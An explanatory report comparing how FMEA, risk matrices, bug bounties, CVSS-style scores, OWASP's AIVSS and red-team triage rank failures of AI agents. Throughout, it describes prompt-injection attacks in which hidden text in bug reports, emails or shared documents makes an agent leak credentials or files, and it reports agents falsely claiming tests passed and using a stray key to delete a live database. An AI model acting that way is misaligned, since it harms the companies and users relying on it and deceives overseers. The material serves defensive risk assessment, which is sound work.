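I think the best defence of FMEA is the thinking it requires before any scoring, which doesn't depend on the RPN. A reader complained that engineers argue endlessly about scores while writing vague failure modes and confusing causes with effects. Even Wheeler, who calls every RPN nonsense, accepts that an FMEA is better than nothing before production, when a team has no data and might otherwise overlook something.

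### The military's risk matrix

A risk matrix is a grid of severity against probability in which each cell has a fixed priority. DSI's *FMECA Criticality Report* reproduces one from an older American military standard for FMEA. The current military version is in MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). Its severity categories cover death, injury, environmental damage and monetary loss, but only monetary loss matters for the imaginary company.

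| Probability | Catastrophic ($10 million or more) | Critical ($1 million to $10 million) | Marginal ($100,000 to $1 million) | Negligible (under $100,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

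For a whole fleet, a "frequent" failure happens continuously, a "probable" one happens frequently, and an "occasional" one happens several times. Deleting a database costs $1 million and happens about six times a year, so it is critical and occasional, which makes it Serious. False test reports, wrong formats and unfinished tasks are negligible and frequent, and misdirected emails are negligible and probable, so all four are Medium. Credential theft is critical and perhaps remote, so it is Medium too.

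The matrix correctly ranks the deleted database first but can't distinguish among the other five failures. It can also rank failures in the wrong order. If each false test report cost $1,000 instead of $150, false reports would cost the company $1,000,000 a month, twice as much as deletions, but the matrix would still rate them only Medium.

The result also depends on whether the team rates probability per task or over a period of time. The standard generally treats a probability below one in a million as improbable. The company deletes a database once in two million tasks, so a team that rated probability per task would call deletions improbable and move them down to Medium. But an agent that carries out a million tasks a month would have a one-in-a-million failure once a month on average.

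### Cox's proof

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that such mistakes result from the grid's design. He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%.

Cox's proof starts from the modest requirement that any risk in a red (highest-priority) cell should be larger than any risk in a green (lowest-priority) one. Risk here means frequency multiplied by severity, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains what follows from this requirement.

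Suppose a green cell and a red cell sit side by side. Both cover frequencies from 0.5 to 0.75, but the green cell covers severities from 0.25 to 0.5 and the red cell from 0.5 to 0.75. A failure near the green cell's top right corner, with a severity of 0.49 and a frequency of 0.74, has a risk of 0.36. One near the red cell's bottom left corner, with a severity and frequency of 0.51, has a risk of 0.26. The green risk is larger, which breaks the requirement.

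If severity rises, frequency has to fall to keep the risk the same, so a line through equal risks slopes downwards. Cell edges are vertical or horizontal, so the line crosses them, and any two cells that share an edge contain some equal risks. Red and green cells therefore can't share an edge, and the matrix needs at least one colour in between. Red cells also can't be in the bottom row or the left column, because those cells include risks close to zero.

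Cox adds two more requirements. A small increase in severity and frequency shouldn't take a failure straight from green to red, and equal risks should get the same colour as far as the grid allows, at least for red and green. Only one colouring of a three-by-three matrix meets all three requirements: green in the left column and bottom row, red in the top right corner, and yellow in the other three cells.

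In the only consistent three-by-three matrix, every failure in the lowest frequency band is green, however severe it is, so the matrix won't draw attention to rare disasters. The military matrix instead rates an improbable catastrophe as Medium. Cox's theorem doesn't carry over directly to the military matrix, because his severity scale stops at 1 and the military matrix's catastrophic category has no upper limit.

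Risk matrices do worst when severe failures are rare and mild ones are common. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) restates Cox's example, in which frequency equals a constant minus severity. Suppose the constant is 0.75 and a two-by-two matrix divides both scales at 0.5. A failure with a frequency of 0.7 and a severity of 0.05 is rated Medium because its frequency is high, but its risk (frequency times severity) is only 0.035. A failure with a frequency of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 is rated Low because it is low on both scales, but its risk is 0.14. Every Medium failure on this line has a smaller risk than every Low one, so choosing the larger risk at random would be right more often than using the matrix.

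Among the imaginary company's known failures, it is also true that the more frequent a failure is, the less severe it is. Wolters Kluwer quotes Cox's warning that this pattern may be common in practice.

Vatanpour and colleagues tested how much the error that Cox predicted matters, using Canadian data on 12 infections that people can catch from donated blood. The more severe infections were much rarer (the correlation between severity and frequency was −0.81). The matrix still put the real infections in the right categories, although risks within the Low category differed by a factor of 1,000. The error appeared only when the researchers added made-up infections. They concluded that people should use matrices to inform decisions but not to make them.

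Badly designed matrices are a more ordinary problem. An article in JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, reports that in most of the papers reviewed, the matrices were coloured inconsistently, with some red cells representing less risk than some yellow ones.

### What counts as a part of an agent

A carmaker can work through a list of parts. An AI agent has a model, instructions, tools and permissions, but the same model writes the emails, picks the files and issues the database commands. If a team lists the model as one part whose function is to choose the next action, its failure mode is "chooses the wrong action", which is too broad to be useful.

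It's more practical to treat each tool as a step in a process, like a step at the drill press. The database tool's function is to change only the data the user wants changed. It could fail by changing the wrong table, or by running on the live database instead of the test copy. One cause of the second failure might be that the same password opens both databases, which an engineer can fix.

Even this list would have missed the key that the agent at PocketOS found in an unrelated file and used. The team has to list everything the agent could reach, not just the tools it was given on purpose.

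Severity depends on the surroundings, so the list also needs separate rows for databases with and without a backup. If 20 tools can each fail in five ways on three kinds of data, the analysis has 300 rows, which would take the whole team 25 hours at five minutes a row. A factory's FMEA can also have hundreds of rows, but a company using AI would have to review many of its rows again whenever it changed the model.

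The occurrence and detection ratings need redoing after each update to the agent, because an update can change how often it fails and how easy its mistakes are to spot. Severity depends mostly on the agent's tools and data, so its rating usually lasts until those change. Barsalou notes that reducing severity takes a change of design, not better prevention or detection. Railway's 48-hour window for undoing deletions was such a change.

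The military standard ranks types of safeguard in a similar way. It puts removing the hazard by design first, followed by design changes that reduce it, engineered safety features, warning devices, and finally signs, procedures and training. For catastrophic and critical hazards, the standard advises against relying on the last group alone. An agent's written instructions belong in that group, so a company that guards its databases only with a sentence in the prompt would go against this advice.

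### How much control the software has

The Department of Defense standard uses a different matrix for software. It states that the probability of a software function failing is hard to determine and can't come from historical data, so it replaces probability with the amount of control the software has. The levels of control range from "autonomous", where nobody can step in before the harm happens, down to "no safety impact". Severity and control together determine how thoroughly engineers must analyse and test the software.

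An agent that can delete a $1 million database before anyone can intervene would be autonomous and critical, which calls for the most thorough checks. Engineers would have to analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. Requiring a person to complete each command could remove the need to analyse the design and code, but only if the system also had redundant, independent safeguards.

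This suits agents well in one respect, because the team doesn't have to guess how often a failure it has never seen will happen. But analysing a language model's code reveals little about what it will do, since its behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers. The standard also asks for less checking of software that only gives people information, but at Meta, an agent that only gave advice led an engineer to expose sensitive data.

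### Failures between the parts

An FMEA usually considers one failure at a time. Barsalou lists this as a weakness because some failures happen only when several events coincide. The PocketOS deletion required a credential problem, a stray key and a hosting provider that didn't ask for confirmation. A team rating these separately might have given each a modest score.

*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) tests FMEA-style ranking on a system whose parts didn't fit together. The system was supposed to check a company's financial documents for errors. One part read every document as if it were an invoice, because it wasn't given the document's type. Another was supposed to compare each document with the others but never received them.

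The researchers created 120 sets of synthetic documents and planted one error in each of 100 sets, such as a wrong total or dates out of order. They ran the system 220 times, including on clean versions of those 100 sets. Automatic monitors recorded 10,453 findings and sorted them by severity, using levels adapted from MIL-STD-882E. The 243 critical findings went to people for review and the 10,210 marginal ones to automated tracking, which reduced the number people had to review by a factor of 43.

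But 220 of the 243 critical findings came from a mistake in the simulation, which had counted hidden files as missing documents. Only 23 were left. The researchers had also set each monitor's severity in advance and sorted the findings by that alone, so the small number of critical findings doesn't show that the marginal ones were harmless.

The monitors' findings looked the same with and without the planted errors, because the system was misreading documents either way. Boston and colleagues conclude that a team has to fix faults in how the system's parts connect before it can measure smaller mistakes.

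Their sorting could have delayed that repair. A single monitor produced 10,057 of the marginal findings, nearly all because the system read other documents as invoices. This was one of the two faults that made the system useless for finding errors, yet its findings went to automated tracking with no human review. A team that ranked faults by number of findings would have put this one first.

Four of the five authors work at Reins AI, which has a commercial interest in this kind of monitoring. The study tested one system with two known faults and includes no data from real use, so it can't show how often severity ratings would lead a team to work on the wrong problem in practice.

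## Bug bounties and vulnerability scores

A bug bounty programme pays outsiders to demonstrate failures, whereas an FMEA team has to imagine how its agent might fail. Most bounty reports therefore describe something a researcher claims to have made the agent do.

### One report's path through a bounty

Suppose a researcher hides instructions in a bug report, and the imaginary company's agent reads them and sends a credential to her server. The company runs a bug bounty, so she reports the flaw.

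A reviewer first checks whether the report is in scope. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, for example, lists the versions of its Copilot assistant that researchers may test and the kinds of flaw that don't normally earn money. One is a prompt injection that has no security impact on anyone but the attacker. The credential theft would pass this check because the company is the victim.

The reviewer then tries to reproduce the attack. Microsoft accepts only flaws that work on the latest version of the product and asks for the ID of the conversation in which the attack happened. This step is harder for AI than for ordinary software. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) points out that many AI flaws depend on chance, which makes them harder to classify, report and fix.

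In Microsoft's severity guide for AI systems, an attack that takes another user's data is Critical if the victim doesn't have to do anything, and Important if the victim has to click on something. If the attacker can only change what the model writes, Microsoft treats the attack as a content issue. The credential theft needs no click, so it would be Critical.

The severity rating helps set the payment and the flaw's place in the repair queue. Microsoft says it always prioritises Important and Critical flaws. But a good report doesn't guarantee a quick repair. Cline left Adnan Khan's warning about its agent unaddressed for more than five weeks.

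The number of people affected so far hardly matters in this process. Even if the credential theft had happened only once, in the researcher's own test, it would still rank above 20,000 wrong file formats. Extra reports of the same flaw don't raise its rank either. Under OpenAI's security bounty rules, only the first person to report a unique flaw that leads to a code or configuration change gets credit.

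### What the payments reward

Microsoft pays between $250 and $30,000 for a flaw in Copilot, depending on its type, its severity and the quality of the report. It pays $30,000 for an excellent report of a Critical flaw that lets an attacker run code, and $10,000 for a poor one. An excellent report of the same type of flaw rated Important, a lower severity, earns $20,000. Because payments reflect the quality of the report as well as severity, a team that repaired flaws in order of payment would fix some Important ones before Critical ones.

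The payment also depends heavily on the type of flaw. Microsoft pays at most $8,000 for "inference manipulation", its category for attacks such as prompt injection that change how a model responds to a request. If the imaginary company used Microsoft's table, an excellent report of the credential theft would earn $8,000 in that category, or $12,000 if the reviewer classed it as information disclosure. Microsoft pays the higher amount when a report qualifies for both. If the thief could get the same credential by running code, the report would earn $30,000, though the potential loss would still be $2,000,000.

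Such differences aren't necessarily mistakes. A bounty has to pay enough to attract researchers, and some kinds of flaw take more skill to find than others, so the size of the payment isn't an estimate of the loss.

Google's payments also depend on the product. In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced a separate bounty for Google's AI products, after the company had paid more than $430,000 for AI-related flaws. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that finding an attack that changes a victim's account or data earns up to $20,000 in a flagship product such as Gemini, and up to $15,000 in a standard product such as AI Studio. The higher payment gives some weight to how many people a flaw could affect, since flagship products presumably have more users.

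OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March for harmful behaviour that doesn't count as an ordinary security flaw. It pays up to $7,500 for reports that describe a severe, consistently reproducible problem and clearly recommend how to fix it, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

| Programme | Highest listed reward | Attacks on agents | Jailbreaks and offensive content |
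|---|---:|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | $7,500 | In scope if hidden text hijacks the agent at least 50% of the time | Out of scope |
| Google AI bounty | $20,000 | In scope if they change a victim's account or leak data, among other effects | Out of scope; users report them inside the product |
| Microsoft Copilot bounty | $30,000 | In scope if they have a security impact on someone besides the attacker | No payment for content issues; Microsoft takes reports separately |

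A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. In May 2025, Anthropic offered invited researchers up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works across many forbidden topics. OpenAI also runs private bounties for particular harms, such as help with biological weapons.

### What nobody gets paid to report

Researchers have little reason to look for flaws that a bounty excludes. OpenAI's exclusion of general jailbreaks is easy to defend, since the examples it gives are a model using rude language or giving out information that anyone could find with a search engine. Paying for such jailbreaks would produce a lot of reports and prevent very little harm.

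Google's exclusions are less clear-cut. SecurityWeek reports that Google's AI bounty doesn't cover prompt injections, jailbreaks or alignment issues (a model behaving in ways its developer didn't intend). But the bounty does cover attacks that leak a victim's data without approval, and an attacker could use a prompt injection to do that. Coverage therefore seems to depend on the attack's effect.

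Kotsovinos and Flynn want people to report unsafe content through a feedback button inside the product. They explain that the button records the model version and the user's context, which engineers need to diagnose the behaviour, and that fixing it usually means retraining the model. This makes sense for a problem that no single code change would fix. But a feedback button can collect many complaints, and a team that sorts them by count will still have trouble with rare, severe failures.

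OpenAI may also pay for flaws outside its listed categories if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The imaginary company's false test reports probably wouldn't meet the second condition. An engineer can close a hole in a permission system, but there may be no single step that stops an agent from saying that tests passed when they didn't.

Companies that build their own agents can't count on their supplier's bounty to find flaws in those agents. For a live hacking event in February and March 2026, Microsoft offered rewards for flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot but excluded agents that users had built insecurely. It also paid nothing for flaws of Moderate severity, which can earn up to $5,000 in the ordinary Copilot bounty.

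### The 50% rule

OpenAI's bounty covers attacks in which somebody else's text hijacks a user's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. The attack must work at least 50% of the time.

Suppose the hidden instructions in the researcher's bug report work only 5% of the time. Under OpenAI's rule, she would earn nothing. But an attacker can file more than one bug report. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

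1 − 0.95^n

This is 49% after 13 attempts and 51% after 14. After 59 attempts it is 95%.

Attackers can also try an attack once on each of many victims. An email that hijacks 5% of the agents that read it would hijack 500 if 10,000 agents read it. One that works half the time would hijack only 50 if 100 agents read it.

The independence assumption may overstate the attacker's chance of success. If the agent resists because of something fixed, such as a filter that recognises the wording, the same text may fail every time. Failed attempts can also expose the attacker. If the company notices one failed attempt in ten and blocks the attacker when it does, each attempt has a 5% chance of success and a 9.5% chance of getting the attacker blocked. The chance of succeeding before being blocked is then 5/(5 + 9.5), or about 34%, even if the attacker is willing to keep trying indefinitely.

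A 34% chance of losing $2,000,000 is still serious. The rule considers how often an attack works but not how much damage it does, so it treats an attack that works 5% of the time like a harmless trick. A credential theft that works 5% of the time and costs the company $2,000,000 when it succeeds costs an average of $100,000 per attempt. An attack that works half the time and costs $10,000 averages only $5,000, yet it meets the threshold and the theft doesn't. A bounty can therefore also neglect rare, severe failures, even though it doesn't rank by count.

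OpenAI uses a different test for other harmful actions by its agents. A report must indicate "plausible and material harm", and the announcement gives no minimum success rate. Deleting a user's database could fall into this category, even if the agent did it without being attacked. The top reward still requires consistent reproduction, which would be hard for a failure that happens once in two million tasks.

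### Why a company might want the rule

Checking reports takes time, and most of them may be invalid. On 1 October 2026 Google paused its bounty for open-source software until 2027. It blamed a large rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). The bounty had paid $100 to $31,337 per flaw. Google still accepted reports about attacks on its software supply chain, and its other bounties stayed open.

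ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026) describes an earlier response to the same problem. AI tools had made it easier to find possible flaws in Android and Chrome, but many of the reports were poor or described flaws nobody could exploit in practice. Google changed its rewards to favour quality and real-world impact over the number of reports.

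Suppose the imaginary company receives 1,000 reports a month, 5% of them valid, and spends half an hour on each. It would spend 500 hours a month reading reports, 475 of them on invalid ones. If nobody can keep up, the report about the credential theft could sit unread behind hundreds of others.

A reproducibility rule lets reviewers reject bad reports quickly. If an attack works at least half the time, five attempts have a 97% chance of producing at least one success, so a reviewer who sees none can reject the report with little risk of a mistake. For an attack that works 5% of the time, the reviewer would need 59 attempts to have similar confidence. At five minutes an attempt, the first check takes 25 minutes and the second takes nearly five hours.

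The company would have to repeat this after the repair. If an attack used to work half the time, a handful of failed attempts in a row is good evidence that the repair helped. If it used to work 5% of the time, ten failed attempts in a row would happen 60% of the time even without a repair.

The exact threshold is harder to defend. OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify how many times a reviewer should try an attack. If the reviewer makes ten attempts and requires five successes, an attack that works 60% of the time will fail about one time in six, and one that works 40% of the time will pass more than a third of the time. The rule is good at separating success rates of 5% and 50%, but it would need many more attempts to reliably separate 40% from 60%.

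A company could keep most of the benefit by lowering the required success rate for attacks that could cause severe harm. It might accept an attack that works 5% of the time if the researcher supplied traces of all her attempts, including the failures, and if a successful attack would cause more than $1,000,000 in losses. A script could then repeat the attack 59 times in a test account while the reviewer did other work. This would take some computing time, and somebody would still have to check that the test account resembled the real one.

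### CVSS, EPSS and SSVC

Many security teams rate flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each flaw's severity from 0 to 10. The scorer answers questions about the attack, such as whether it works over the internet, whether the attacker needs an account and whether the victim has to do anything. Other questions cover the damage to the secrecy, accuracy and availability of data, in the attacked system and in others connected to it. A published formula turns the answers into a score.

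A CVSS severity score depends on how much harm a flaw can do, but it also falls when the attack is difficult. In one example from OWASP, a software security non-profit, malware on a maintenance laptop feeds false data to an agent that runs a water treatment plant, and the agent shuts down a city's water supply. This scores 6.9 (Medium), partly because the attacker needs a highly trusted laptop on the plant's own network. In another example, an agent loads an open-source library that an attacker has altered, and the attacker takes over the computer. This scores 9.3 (Critical) because the attack works over the internet and needs no account or click.

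The CVSS score also leaves out whether anyone is likely to attack. Ahmed (2026) argues in *Why Vulnerability Management Must Move Beyond CVSS* that companies should also consider how exploitable a flaw is, what it exposes and what an attacker could reach through it.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that anyone will exploit a given publicly catalogued flaw in the next 30 days. A flaw with a CVSS severity score of 9.8 and an EPSS probability of 0.1% may be less urgent than one with a CVSS score of 7.5 and a probability of 60%.

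Of these systems, EPSS comes closest to giving a frequency, but it wouldn't help the imaginary company much. It covers only flaws listed in the public CVE catalogue, and a weakness in one company's private agent normally isn't listed there. It also forecasts attacks anywhere in the world, so it doesn't give the number of attacks that one company should expect.

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with a decision tree. A team answers questions such as whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, how exposed the system is and how much harm would follow. The answers lead to an instruction, such as to defer the repair, schedule it, do it sooner than usual or do it immediately. "Stakeholder-specific" means that different organisations use different trees, because the company that wrote the software and a hospital that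 runs it make different decisions.

A decision tree avoids the main mathematical fault of the risk priority number, which is that it multiplies ratings that are only ranks. The tree's results still depend on its designers, who decide which combination of answers leads to which instruction. OWASP is drafting such trees for AI agents.

All three systems deal with flaws that an attacker could exploit, so they fit accidents badly. Intigriti, a company that runs bug bounties, argues that CVSS suits many AI security flaws but not harmful outputs or unsafe use of tools. For those, it recommends that each company build a severity scale around the worst harms its product could cause. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed a separate scale for jailbreaks that would grade them by the capabilities an attacker gains, their scope and how easy they are to deploy, according to Ferreira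 (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

### OWASP's score for agents

OWASP has adapted CVSS for AI agents in its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). It released version 0.8 on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). AIVSS is based on the idea that the same flaw does more damage in an agent than in ordinary software. For example, it is dangerous if an attacker can trick a reporting tool into running a database query, but worse if the tool is an agent that can also interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

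The team starts with the flaw's CVSS score and rates the agent on ten factors. Each factor gets 0 if absent, 0.5 if limited and 1 if fully present. Here are invented ratings for the imaginary company's agent.

| Factor | What it measures | Rating |
|---|---|---:|
| Autonomy | Acting without human approval | 1 |
| Tools | Number and power of the tools | 1 |
| Language | Acting on plain-language instructions | 1 |
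| Context | Using information about its surroundings to make decisions | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | Doing different things with identical inputs | 1 |
| Opacity | Difficulty of tracing why it acted | 0.5 |
| Persistence | Remembering things between sessions | 0.5 |
| Identity | Switching between roles or accounts | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Working with other agents | 0 |
| Self-modification | Changing its own tools or running code it has written | 1 |
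| Total | | 6.5 |

The team then calculates how much the agent's abilities add to the CVSS score:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor total ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown that an attack works, and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. The final score is:

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The mitigation factor is 1 if the company has weak safeguards or none, 0.83 if it has partial ones and 0.67 if it has strong ones that it has tested.

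Suppose the credential theft has a CVSS score of 6.0. The researcher has shown that it works, and the company has partial safeguards. The uplift is 4 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 2.5. Adding it to 6.0 gives 8.5, and multiplying by 0.83 gives 7.1. AIVSS uses the same bands as CVSS, so the theft moves from Medium (4.0 to 6.9) to High (7.0 to 8.9).

The breakdown can also help a team choose a repair. In OWASP's example, the agent's abilities raise a flaw's score from 2.1 to 7.1. OWASP advises the team to restrict the agent, for instance by removing tools or requiring more human approval, because patching the original flaw wouldn't reduce the risk much. The same restriction might also prevent accidents that no attacker causes.

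### What the agent score leaves out

AIVSS has no term for how often a failure occurs, so a credential theft that works 5% of the time gets the same 7.1 as one that works 90% of the time. The threat multiplier doesn't measure frequency either, because it records only whether an attack exists. If criminals began using the attack every day, the multiplier would rise from 0.97 to 1 and the score would still round to 7.1.

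OWASP writes that because agents are unpredictable, assessors should consider how likely an attack is to succeed, not just whether it is possible. But the formula adds points for unpredictability, so a score can fall when an attack becomes more likely to succeed. Suppose the company makes its agent completely predictable, and the attack now works every time instead of occasionally. The non-determinism rating falls from 1 to 0, the factor total falls to 5.5, and the score drops from 7.1 to 6.8, which lowers the theft to Medium.

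The formula also gives serious flaws similar scores. In the first eight of OWASP's ten worked examples, the CVSS scores run from 5.8 to 9.4, but the AIVSS scores run only from 8.9 to 10.0, and seven of the eight are rated Critical. OWASP warns that its scores are only ranks, like the ratings in an FMEA, and advises teams to treat scores in the same band as equal. A team that followed this advice would have seven flaws tied for first place. However, the examples assume weak safeguards, and OWASP chose them to illustrate major risks, so a real company's scores would probably be more spread out.

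A single judgment can decide whether a flaw is rated Critical. In the example that missed the Critical band, an employee plants false information in the database that a public relations agent consults, and the agent leaks company data. This flaw scores 8.9. Four of its ten factors are below the maximum, and raising any one of them by half a point would bring the score to 9.1, which is Critical.

The mitigation factor can matter even more. A flaw with the maximum score of 10 drops to 6.7 if the company has strong safeguards, so no flaw in a well-protected agent can rank above Medium. OWASP calls the 0.67 multiplier provisional and plans to adjust it as companies report how well their safeguards work. For now, a team that overestimates its safeguards could rate its worst flaw two bands too low.

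### The six failures in a bounty

A bounty would treat the imaginary company's failures very differently from a table of counts.

| Failure mode | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Credential theft by prompt injection | Eligible if the researcher can reproduce it |
| Unrecoverable deletion of a production database | Perhaps eligible, but probably no outside reporter |
| Confidential email to the wrong person | Perhaps eligible, but hard to reproduce |
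| False report that tests passed | Probably out of scope |
| Unfinished task | Out of scope |
| Wrong file format | Out of scope |

The credential theft, which no trace has ever shown, would come first. This is a real advantage over counting, because the company can learn about an attack before a criminal uses it. It would also have part of the frequency it lacks. The researcher's tests show how often an attempt succeeds, and the company can combine that with a guess about the number of attempts:

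expected loss = attempts per month × success rate × loss per theft

If the attack works half the time, one attempt every two months would cost an average of $500,000 a month, as much as the deleted databases. If it works 5% of the time, five attempts a month would cost the same. An attack that OpenAI's rule would exclude could tie for first place among all the company's failures. The number of attempts is still a guess, and a bounty program can't be used to estimate it, because researchers attack the agent for the reward and under rules that criminals ignore.

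A month without reports wouldn't be reassuring either. The agent might be safe, but the rewards might also be too small, or researchers might be working on other products.

The deleted database poses a different problem, because people outside the company may not know about it and the employee who lost the data will report it to the engineers instead of the bounty program. Even a researcher who suspected that the agent could delete a database would struggle to prove it with ordinary tasks, since she would probably need to run millions of them to see one deletion.

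The conditions that make the deletion possible are much easier to demonstrate. At PocketOS, anyone with access to the test system could have used a harmless command to show that the stray key worked on the live database, with the same result every time. That flaw would pass a 50% rule, and removing the key is a self-contained fix. A company that opened its bounty to its own staff, and paid for reports of unnecessary access as well as successful attacks, might learn about such a key before an agent used it.

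## Sorting what red teams find

A company can have a red team attack its agent instead of waiting for outsiders to report flaws. The team reports each attack that worked, with a trace and a record of the effort it took, such as the number of attempts and the access the attacker needed. Because the team also knows which attempts failed, it can calculate how often an attack works.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of Microsoft's red team up to October 2024. For each finding, the team records who was acting, what they did, which weakness let them do it and what harm could follow. In one example, a scammer sends an email with hidden instructions, and an assistant that summarises the inbox gives its user a malicious link. The weakness is that models struggle to tell their instructions from the text they are reading.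 The harm depends on the link, which might steal data or install malware.

### Starting from the harm

Microsoft's team decides what to test by picking a harm and working backwards to the ways somebody could cause it. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that this is more likely to find real risks than starting from a list of attacks.

At the imaginary company, the red team might start with an outcome, such as the permanent loss of a production database. An attacker could cause that by hiding a command in a document. An employee could also cause it by asking the agent to tidy up a test system that happens to contain a key to the live one. A team that started from a list of attacks would probably miss the second case, because the employee isn't attacking anything.

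Red teams can narrow their search by considering what the system can do and where people use it. A small model that can't read encoded text can't follow instructions hidden in it, so testing for that wastes time. The same model can do far more damage when it summarises patient records than when it helps with short stories.

The team also found that simple attacks often work as well as sophisticated ones. Many researchers study attacks that require calculations on a model's internal numbers, which most commercial systems don't let outsiders access. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a study of 100 web pages that had slipped past a phishing detector, some using tricks as basic as cropping or stretching a logo. If two attacks would do the same harm, one that takes an afternoon of typing is more urgent than one that requires a computing cluster.

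Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when an attack produces it, and that most safety research overlooks the accidental kind. Their testers therefore also play ordinary users, including people in distress who turn to a chatbot for help.

### From a pile of attacks to a decision

Suppose the imaginary company's red team records 60 successful attacks in two weeks. Forty of them are different wordings of a bug report that gets the agent to send out a credential. These 40 count as one finding, because they exploit one weakness and one repair should stop them all. Counting them as 40 findings would only measure how long the testers spent on bug reports. If the repair stops only half the wordings, the team has two findings.

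Next, the team has to confirm that each attack really worked. Models often do the judging, and they make mistakes. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the effect of those mistakes on the success rate:

measured rate = (share of real successes the judge recognises × true rate) + (share of failed attacks the judge mistakes for successes × (1 − true rate))

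If an attack works 1% of the time, and the judge flags 90% of successful attacks and 2% of failed ones, the measured success rate is 0.9% + 1.98%, or about 2.9%. More than two thirds of the apparent successes would be false alarms. The judge's errors can also differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues mention that two judges often misclassified a safe habit of Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

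It helps to have more than one judge check whether an attack succeeded. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) had three judge models vote on every apparent success from hundreds of thousands of attempts. But three judges can still make the same mistake. For an agent, it is often better to check the result directly, for example by seeing whether a credential arrived at the test server.

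The team then rates the harm, and some "successes" harm nobody. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at 160 prompts that an earlier study had treated as harmful, including one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that only one of the ten prompts about political activities would clearly lead the model to break OpenAI's rules if it complied. Other answers are hard to rate without training, so Microsoft's team asks specialists to judge some answers on subjects such as medicine.

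The hardest step is judging how likely a real attacker or user is to reach the same failure. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest considering cost, since the practical aim of security is to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain. An attack that works 5% of the time takes 20 attempts on average. At ten minutes an attempt, that is a little over three hours' work, which is not much for a credential that gives access to a company's systems. If each attempt required a new account and a week's wait, few attackers would try it.

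Finally, somebody decides whether to block the release, fix the flaw or accept it. For an agent already in use, blocking can mean switching off a tool. The decisions at the imaginary company might look like this, with invented success rates.

| Finding | Success rate | Loss if it happened | Who could cause it | Decision |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Agent writes insults after long coaxing | 90% | under $100 | The user who asks for them | Accept |
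| Text in a shared document makes the agent email a confidential file to a stranger | 30% | $10,000 | Anyone who can share a document | Repair |
| Agent uses a stray key to delete the live database | 10% | $1,000,000 | An employee, by accident | Block |
| Text in a bug report makes the agent send out a credential | 5% | $2,000,000 | Anyone who can file a report | Block |

The average success rate is about 34%. Stopping all the insults would cut it to 11%, but the company would be just as exposed to theft.

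Microsoft's red team finds risks but leaves fixing them to the product teams. One finding was an outdated video component that could have let an attacker reach a service's internal systems. The fix was to update the component and cut it off from the network, which should also limit the damage from its next flaw. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report how many findings the product teams fixed, so we can't tell from their account whether severe ones were more likely to be fixed.

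### Why a success rate is not a frequency

Red teams choose inputs they expect to cause trouble, so a 5% success rate in their attempts doesn't show that 5% of the agent's tasks will go wrong. If 5% did, the imaginary company would see 50,000 stolen credentials in a month of a million tasks, but it has seen none.

The rate also depends on how many attempts the testers allow themselves. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that published rates usually measure the share of goals an attacker achieves, and that studies differ on how many attempts count towards one goal. In one study, a new attack scored 89% and an older one 31%, but the new attack had 392 attempts at each goal, while the researchers judged only one reply from the older attack. An attack that works one time in 100 has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

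Chouldechova and colleagues then gave an older model, Llama 2, 160 harmful requests without using any tricks. They repeated each request 50 times, with the model set to choose its words very randomly, and it complied at least once with 83% of the requests. The best attack in an earlier study of the same model had a success rate of 88%. The studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of that attack's success may have come from repeated attempts.

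### The hijacking tests of January 2025

Averaging over different goals has another problem, which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) demonstrated early on. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, CAISI tested agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) in simulated workplaces, banks and travel services. Each agent had an ordinary task and came across hidden instructions to do something else.

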